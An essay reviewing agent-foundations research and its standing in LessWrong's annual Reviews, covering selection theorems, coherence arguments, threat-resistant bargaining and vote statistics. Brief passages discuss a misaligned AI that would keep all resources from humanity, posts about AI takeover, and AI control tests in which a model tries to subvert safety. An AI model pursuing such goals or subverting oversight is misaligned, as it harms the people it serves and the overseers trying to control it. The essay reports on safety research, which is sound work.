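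The case for the framework is stronger when some variables summarize others. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gas whose temperature is determined by the energies of its particles and measured by a slightly unreliable thermometer. The thermometer's reading depends on the gas, but once the temperature is known, the particles' energies give no further information about the reading. The temperature likewise adds nothing once the energies are known. No causal graph can represent all of these facts under the usual rules for inferring independence from the arrows. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that factored spaces can represent every pattern of independence that such graphs can, and some that the graphs can't. They were interested in using this to interpret neural networks but did not develop the idea.

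In the 2021 talk, Garrabrant suspected that his theorem would extend to infinite sets with finitely many factors, but not to sets with infinitely many. In *A Theory of Structural Independence*, Mayer (2024) proved a version for any number of factors, restricted to probability distributions compatible with a fixed reference distribution. He also generalized the two-bit example by showing that if one quantity is independent of its sum with another, and this independence is not a coincidence, then the first is a cause of the second. Mayer described this as a toy setting and left practical methods for finding causes to later work.

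"Finite Factored Sets" received only one written review. The reviewer had thought about the framework a good deal over a year or two but kept going back to Pearl's diagrams, and suspected this was partly because of a dislike of combinatorics. Other readers may have had similar trouble with the framework. LessWrong's tag page for *Finite Factored Sets* lists 189 karma for Magdalena Wache's illustrated explanation from December 2022, and 157 for the original talk. Garrabrant was most excited about using factored sets to model agents, including as a successor to his Cartesian frames, but the later mathematics is mostly about independence and causation.

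### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth (2021) noted that theorists usually describe an agent's goal as a utility function but disagree about what the function should score. He also doubted that a utility function was the right kind of object for representing human goals. He wanted to know an agent's "type signature", by which he meant what its parts are, what passes between them and the world, and how they relate to the physical system that contains them.

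He proposed studying the processes that produce agents. Evolution selects among organisms, training selects among AI systems, and markets select among firms. A selection theorem is a result about what type of agent such a selection pressure will favour across a broad class of environments. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a later explainer, adds that an AI researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others is also applying selection.

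One simple example in Wentworth's follow-up post *Some Existing Selection Theorems* is the Kelly criterion. Suppose traders can repeatedly bet any part of their wealth, at even odds, on something that happens 60% of the time. A trader who wants the highest expected wealth should bet everything each time. After ten bets, this trader has on average about six times the original stake, but only a 0.6% chance of having any money left. A trader who maximizes the expected *logarithm* of wealth bets 20% each time, and their wealth grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. With probability 1, no other strategy has a higher long-run growth rate. The theorem predicts that, after enough bets, traders who act as if they care about the logarithm of wealth will hold most of the money, but it gives no reason why anyone ought to care about it.

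Another example is the "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), the proof shows that under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as orderly as possible must act deterministically. People often cite the theorem for the much stronger claim that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, but a thermostat with one fixed response would act deterministically without modelling anything.

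Wentworth's repair, "Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem", came 106th in the same vote. It adds a delay and limited memory. For example, a doctor might see a patient's test results, keep only brief notes, and learn later which decision to make. To serve for any decision, the notes must record how likely each illness is given the results, and because space is short, they should record nothing else. In general, if the later decisions are varied enough, the best use of a limited memory is to store the probabilities a Bayesian would assign to the system's possible states. This is a real result about internal structure, but it assumes that the agent has a separate memory and that selection favours keeping it small.

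### The dispute over coherence arguments

The best-known selection theorems are coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred fruit. After three swaps, they have the fruit they started with and three fewer pennies. In "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities", which was eligible for the 2019 Review, Eliezer Yudkowsky used cases like this to argue that an agent that avoids such losses must act as if it maximizes expected utility. Many people on LessWrong took such arguments as a reason to expect advanced AI to pursue goals single-mindedly.

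Rohin Shah's "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior", which came 12th in the 2018 Review, pointed out that *any* behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes expected utility if the utility function assigns 1 to the exact course of events in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other. The theorem rules out behaviour only if one first limits what the utility function may score, such as to the amount of money or fruit the agent ends up with, and the theorem does not require that limit.

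In his review, Daniel Filan accepted the main argument but thought the title went a little too far, since no coherent agent would agree to give away unlimited money for nothing. He valued the post because it narrowed the valid reasons to be alarmed about goal-directed AI. Shah wrote in his own review that he was somewhat sad the post was still important. He had thought the point was obvious once stated, but didn't think the community believed it yet.

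The argument continued when Yudkowsky's post came up for review. Wentworth defended it by arguing that almost any agent with a large effect on the world needs resources such as energy or money, so one can work out its other preferences from what it will trade for them. Another reviewer thought this reasonable but said it was a different argument, because it relied on economic incentives. The reviewer also doubted that it could support specific claims about how an AI would think, such as Yudkowsky's claim that deferring to humans is unnatural for an advanced mind. Somebody suggested that thinking itself uses resources, so effective minds must trade them off without waste. The reviewer asked what anyone could have predicted from that principle about how humans would come to differ from monkeys. Others thought the post belonged in the collection whether or not it was right, because it had been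 so influential.

By 2021 the defence had become more modest. Katja Grace's "Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior", which ranked 123rd, claims only that there is a pressure towards such behavior. This fits Wentworth's framework well. A coherence theorem typically says that if a strategy doesn't maximize expected utility, some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. This becomes a prediction only if a selection process can find the better strategy and the "bets" in the theorem correspond to something the agent faces. Wentworth also listed assumptions that tend to go unstated in these theorems, including that there is a resource like money and that the agent has no internal state that affects its preferences.

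The last assumption fails for markets, the standard example of a system that nobody can easily exploit. What a market will trade depends on who currently holds the wealth, and economists have long known that it need not behave like a single utility maximizer. Wentworth argued that a committee is a better model. For example, two people might share a car, with each able to veto a change. One wants speed and the other wants safety, so they won't swap a fast car for a safe one or a safe car for a fast one. They won't even swap the safe car for a fast one with slightly better brakes. Nobody can take their money by leading them through a cycle of trades, but no single utility function describes their choices. It would have to rate the two original cars equally, since they won't swap either for the other, and therefore rate the improved fast car above the safe one. Wentworth had proved this result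 only for choices without uncertainty.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Shah said that people wrongly expected him to oppose this kind of research. His point had always been that coherence arguments need a further assumption, such as a resource that the agent values only for what it can be traded for. Wentworth thought the existing theorems had serious problems and failed for humans because their assumptions were too strong. They had little left to disagree about in the logic. The remaining question was an empirical one about how strongly training or competition penalizes waste in real systems.

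### Reviews and later results

Wentworth expected good enough selection theorems to solve most of the hardest parts of alignment. When Shah asked how, he answered that researchers trying to learn human values from behaviour need better assumptions about what values are, and that the theorems could provide them. The theorems could also show researchers what to look for inside a trained system that might be hiding an agent with its own goals.

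The user DragonGod wrote the longest review and considered selection theorems the most promising kind of agent foundations research. DragonGod compared them to results in complexity theory. Any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs at least about n log n comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer it runs on. A selection theorem might likewise guarantee something about safety regardless of how developers build their systems. But DragonGod doubted that "agent" was the right category. Large language models with only pretraining don't look much like agents, so theorems about agents might not apply to the systems that matter. DragonGod proposed studying whatever optimization produces, whether or not it is an agent.

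Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, called the programme one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment, because it applies directly to systems built with machine learning. Thomas Kwa later concluded that any coherence argument should ultimately be an argument about selection. But he had seen little research on selection theorems in the couple of years since the post, and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field yet.

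One result about decision theory had appeared almost at once. Linda Linsefors commented that she and three co-authors had put simple learning algorithms in environments that respond to the probabilities with which an agent acts, as well as to its actions. An agent facing a predictor is in this situation. They then proved results about how the algorithms behave, and Wentworth agreed that this was a selection theorem.

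More theorems followed in 2025 and 2026, mostly about world models. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, and shows how to extract those predictions from its choices. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), from the research group Dovetail, removes both assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which cites Wentworth's programme as its model, assumes only that the agent performs well on average across a set of tests. It proves that if enough of the tests have one clearly better answer, such an agent must have a memory that distinguishes situations calling for different predictions.

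Other work shows how little such theorems can mean. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds Conant and Ashby's original theorem of no immediate use for neural networks, because its premises rarely hold in practice. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) offers a much more general replacement, under which one can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though this may not be the only or the most useful interpretation. Shah had made a similar complaint about utility functions, which one can attribute to anything. The theorems about prediction avoid this problem better, since they identify something specific that a capable agent must have learned. But they take the agent's goals as given, so they don't show whether training tends to produce an agent with goals of its own.

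## The 2022 Review, and whether the share shrank

The vote on posts from 2022 took place in January 2024. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 333 people cast 5,007 votes on 168 posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" came first and his "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" second. Paul Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin", "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", came third.

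"AGI Ruin" argues that people will have to align a superhuman AI on the first serious attempt, because failure would leave nobody to try again, and that methods that work on weaker systems may stop working on stronger ones. "Death With Dignity" says that MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, did not expect to solve the problem in time. One reviewer guessed that this post was the main reason most newcomers to alignment joined the field the following year. Many of them had apparently assumed that MIRI would solve the problem.

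Three posts that do or defend theory reached the top 50. They came 21st, 27th and 42nd.

### Bargaining without rewarding threats

The 21st-placed post, "Threat-Resistant Bargaining Megapost: Introducing the ROSE Value", is by Diffractor, Vanessa Kosoy's co-author on infra-Bayesianism. A bargaining value is a rule for dividing the gains when several parties cooperate. Under most of these rules, a party's share depends partly on what it could do if the talks failed, which can include hurting the others.

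The "CoCo" value of the economists Adam and Ehud Kalai is an example. It applies to two parties who can pay each other money. Each starts with half of the best total they could reach together. The next step is a hypothetical contest in which each tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible, and half the winning margin is then moved from the loser to the winner. Suppose a baker earns $100 a day and the neighbour earns nothing. The baker wins the contest by $100 and so gets 50 + 50 = $100, while the neighbour gets nothing, as one would hope. Now suppose the neighbour could burn down the bakery, but would lose $10 by doing so. In the contest the neighbour would do it, since finishing $10 behind is better than finishing $100 behind. The baker now gets 50 + 5 = $55, and the neighbour gets $45 for leaving the bakery alone.

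A society that used this rule would give everyone a reason to acquire the power to destroy things. Diffractor designed the ROSE value so that this power doesn't earn anyone a larger share.

This is also a question for decision theory, because such threats are profitable only against people who give in. Once the neighbour has made the threat, paying $45 looks better to the baker than losing $100. But if the neighbour can predict that the baker will refuse, carrying out the threat would cost the neighbour $10 and gain nothing. A baker who follows the policy that would have been best to commit to beforehand therefore refuses, and usually isn't threatened. This policy doesn't help against a neighbour who would burn the bakery anyway.

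Refusing every unfair offer can prevent deals between honest people who disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky had suggested years earlier that one should sometimes accept an unfair offer, but rarely enough that the proposer expects less from it than from a fair one. If two people are dividing $10 and one proposes to keep $6, the other might accept 80% of the time. The proposer then expects $4.80, which is less than the $5 from an even split, and an honest disagreement still usually ends in a deal. The method needs a standard of fairness, which a bargaining value can supply.

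### Why a misaligned AI would not have to share

"Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things", by Nate Soares of MIRI, came 27th. It is about updateless decision theory and related theories, which let agents that follow them cooperate with one another where ordinary agents would not. Some readers had concluded, mistakenly in Soares's view, that even an AI with alien goals might therefore leave humanity a few stars out of a general habit of cooperation.

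Soares's argument starts from Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it expects the player to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The kind of agent he has in mind takes only the first box, because it does better that way. In his variation, somebody fills both boxes without predicting anything, and the same agent takes both, since it never had a preference for taking one box. Likewise, an AI that wants paperclips will cooperate with a copy of itself if that yields more paperclips, and it will share the universe with humans only if sharing yields more paperclips than taking everything.

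Humans might try to give the AI a reason to share by resolving to build it only if it would later repay them. But this requires them to tell, before they switch it on, whether it would keep the bargain. If they can't, a system that would repay them is no more likely to be built than one that wouldn't, so repaying them gains it nothing. People who could read an AI's intentions that well might also be able to build one that shared their goals.

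One reviewer accepted several of these points but thought the post didn't address the main claim it needed to refute, that a misaligned AI might spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on people. The reviewer objected that Soares switches halfway through to arguing about a share of half the universe. This is a strong objection. Soares shows that decision theory gives the AI no general reason to be generous, but a very weak reason of some other kind might be enough if the AI only had to give up a trillionth of its resources.

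### Wentworth's case for exact definitions

John Wentworth's "Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation", which came 42nd, is the most direct defence of the field among the year's leading posts. Wentworth argued that some formal definitions don't fail under strong optimization, and gave an example from security. He was replying to the many people who conclude from Goodhart's law that any formal statement of what we want will eventually fail.

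Suppose engineers worry that a device leaks information about its internal signals by radio. They adjust it until the radio noise has zero correlation with the signals, but an eavesdropper still recovers information by using more complicated statistics. For example, if the signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the noise is X², the correlation between them is zero, but the noise always reveals whether the signal was 0. If the engineers instead make the *mutual information* zero, the noise and the signals are statistically independent, so no eavesdropper can learn anything about the signals from the noise. Mutual information captures what the engineers meant by leakage, for which correlation was only a proxy. Wentworth called a definition that captures the intended concept in this way a "True Name".

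On this view, the job of agent foundations is to find True Names for things like goals, optimization and human values before anyone optimizes hard for a bad proxy. The argument gives good reason to think a rough definition might not be good enough, but less reason to expect that human values have a True Name at all. Richard Ngo had doubted the field on this point in 2018.

A fourth post, Scott Garrabrant's "Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority", is a borderline case. It came 17th, above the other three, and offers a new argument for the Kelly criterion. The argument divides a person's money among their hypotheses in proportion to probability. Suppose two opposing hypotheses have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and bets are at even odds. Someone maximizing expected wealth bets all the money on the 60% hypothesis, including the other hypothesis's share. A Kelly bettor bets each share on its own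 hypothesis, and the two bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of 20% of the money, the familiar Kelly result. One reviewer thought there was a decent chance that Garrabrant's series on this subject was the most important contribution of 2022, but wasn't confident.

### Counting the posts

The narrow count includes only posts that work on or defend agent foundations or decision theory. The broad count adds posts that rely on concepts from these fields, including critiques. "Language-model posts" are posts about large language models or about interpreting the internals of neural networks. The figures for 2023 come from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*.

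| | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts published in the year | 1,703 | 4,506 | 5,330 | 6,264 |
| Voters | 59 | 238 | 333 | 408 |
| Theory in the ten highest AI posts (narrow) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Language-model posts in the ten highest AI posts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Theory in the top 50 (narrow) | – | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Language-model posts in the top 50 | – | 1 | 7 | 7 |

2018 has no top-50 figure because its ballot had only 75 posts, and the top 50 would have been two thirds of them. The four theory posts of 2018 are "Embedded Agents", "The Rocket Alignment Problem", "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" and "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated".

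The top-ten row appears to fall steeply up to 2022, and the broad count for the same lists also falls, from six in 2018 to five in 2021 and two in 2022. But the top 50 shows no fall between 2021 and 2022. Its broad count rises from about five to about eleven, mostly because of essays on what reward does to a trained system, such as "Reward is not the optimization target" (5th).

These figures are small enough that a single post can change them. "Infra-Bayesian physicalism" missed the top 50 of 2021 by one place. "The Plan", Wentworth's account of how he hoped to solve alignment, came 22nd that year and could count as a defence of agent foundations. Similarly, "Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority" could count as decision theory in 2022. The 2021 figure for the ten highest AI posts drops to one if two essays by Holden Karnofsky on humanity's long-run future count as AI posts.

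The result also depends on the cut-off. In the top 100, the narrow count fell from about seven in 2021 to four in 2022. After Wentworth's, the next theory post in 2022 was "Impossibility results for unbounded utilities", in 85th place, whereas in 2021 several had ranked in the fifties and seventies. The highest-ranked theory posts did as well in 2022 as in 2021, but fewer others made the top 100.

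### Did language models push theory out?

Most of the ten highest-ranked AI posts in the 2022 results are about how large the danger from AI is, how it might arise and what to do about it. None is language-model research, so such research did not take theory's place among them. Besides the top three, the ten include Katja Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI", Ajeya Cotra's account of how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover, and a short story about such a takeover.

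"Simulators", the highest-ranked post on language models, came 15th overall and eleventh among posts on AI. RobertM (2023) reported in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* that it had been third at the nomination stage. The post argues that a model like GPT is better understood as a simulator, which can produce many different characters, than as an agent with its own goal. One reviewer thought this central claim was wrong and had led many people to confident mistakes. Another had found it obvious at first, but later valued having a name for the idea when talking to people who assumed that GPT was trying to maximize something.

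"Simulators" is also about what kind of thing a trained system is, which is close to a question in agent foundations. The next language-model post, "chinchilla's wild implications" (24th), is about how much training data is left for larger models. The rest, from 31st place down, are mostly about interpretability.

Theory kept about the same number of places in 2022, but its share of the AI posts shrank because the number of other AI posts grew quickly. Judging by titles, the number of posts about AI in the top 50 doubled, from about 15 in 2021 to about 30 in 2022. LessWrong's own categories are stricter but show the same change. In *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, nine winners from 2021 are under "ai", and three are theory. For 2022 there are nineteen, and two are theory, because the site puts the ROSE post under "rationality".

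Language-model posts account for six of the roughly fifteen extra places that AI posts took in the top 50 in 2022. Posts on risk and strategy, and on how training shapes an AI's goals, account for most of the others. All of these extra places had previously gone to posts on subjects other than AI, such as practical advice and essays on reasoning.

### What else changed between the votes

The fall from four to zero among the ten highest-ranked AI posts is largely due to the growth of the forum. *2018 Review* mentions that only 20 of the 75 posts on the first ballot were about AI, so half of them were certain to make the AI top ten. By 2022 the forum published more than three times as many posts a year, and the AI top ten had become so much more selective that a subject could produce as much good work as before and still disappear from it.

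The electorate grew more than fivefold over the same period, but newcomers can't have changed the ranking very much, even if they had less patience for mathematics. All 59 voters in 2018 had at least 1,000 karma. In 2022 there were 121 such voters, who cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes. The organisers of the 2023 Review wrote that in earlier years these users' votes had counted three times as much as other people's. If the average vote was equally strong in both groups, everyone else had only about a fifth of the total influence in 2022. However, the voters with at least 1,000 karma in 2022 were not all the same people as those in 2018.

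The need for a written review may have hurt theory posts more than others. In 2022, 363 posts had enough preliminary votes to go forward, but 195 never reached the ballot because nobody reviewed them. Reviewing a long mathematical post takes work, and few users can do it well. "Finite Factored Sets" had only one written review the year before and would have dropped out of the vote without it.

ChatGPT's release is a less convincing explanation than it first appears for any fall in the share between the 2021 and 2022 Reviews, because both votes took place after it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and LessWrong's page about the Review dates the 2021 results to 1 February 2023. The vote on 2022 posts came about a year later, when the importance of language models was widely recognised. Voters had lived with ChatGPT for two months in the first vote and fourteen in the second, and the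 extra year might have changed their views somewhat. ChatGPT marks a bigger difference between the 2018 Review and either of the later two, but the forum had also changed in many other ways by then.

### The 2023 and 2024 Reviews

Language-model research did come first in the next Review, which covered posts from 2023. The top post, "AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion", tests ways to get useful work safely out of a language model even if the model is trying to cause harm. Three more of the ten highest-ranked AI posts were about language models, including one on steering GPT-2 by adding a vector to its internal activity.

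Theory recovered in the same vote. "Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques", an examination of Wentworth's research, came 14th, and "Natural Latents: The Math", which Wentworth posted, came 17th. A natural latent is, roughly, a quantity that one can work out from any of several parts of a system and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. For example, one can estimate the temperature of a gas from any small region, and once it is known, observing one region adds almost no information about distant ones. Kosoy's progress report on her own research programme came 47th.

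There were also many more theory posts further down the ranking, with about eleven in the top 100 compared with four the year before. They included Abram Demski's "FixDT" (57th) and Andrew Critch's proof about when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate (70th). "There are no coherence theorems", a new attack on coherence arguments, came only 200th. The organisers had changed the weighting again, multiplying each vote by a number that rises slowly with the voter's karma. This gave long-standing users more influence than before, which may have helped the theorists. Even so, it is hard to argue that posts about language models were driving theory out in a year when both did better.

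*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives 363 voters and 4,826 posts published, both fewer than the year before. Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on decision theory had come 76th among posts from 2021, took first place and had six posts in the top 50. The organisers singled out Kosoy for her reviews, so at least one specialist in theory was still doing a large share of the judging.

MIRI had been the field's main institution. In January 2024, the month of the vote on 2022 posts, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations team left later that year. These changes came too late to affect what people wrote in 2022 or 2023. Their effect on the Reviews would appear in posts from the second half of 2024 onwards. By then, some of the field's most prominent work, including Wentworth's, was already coming from outside MIRI.
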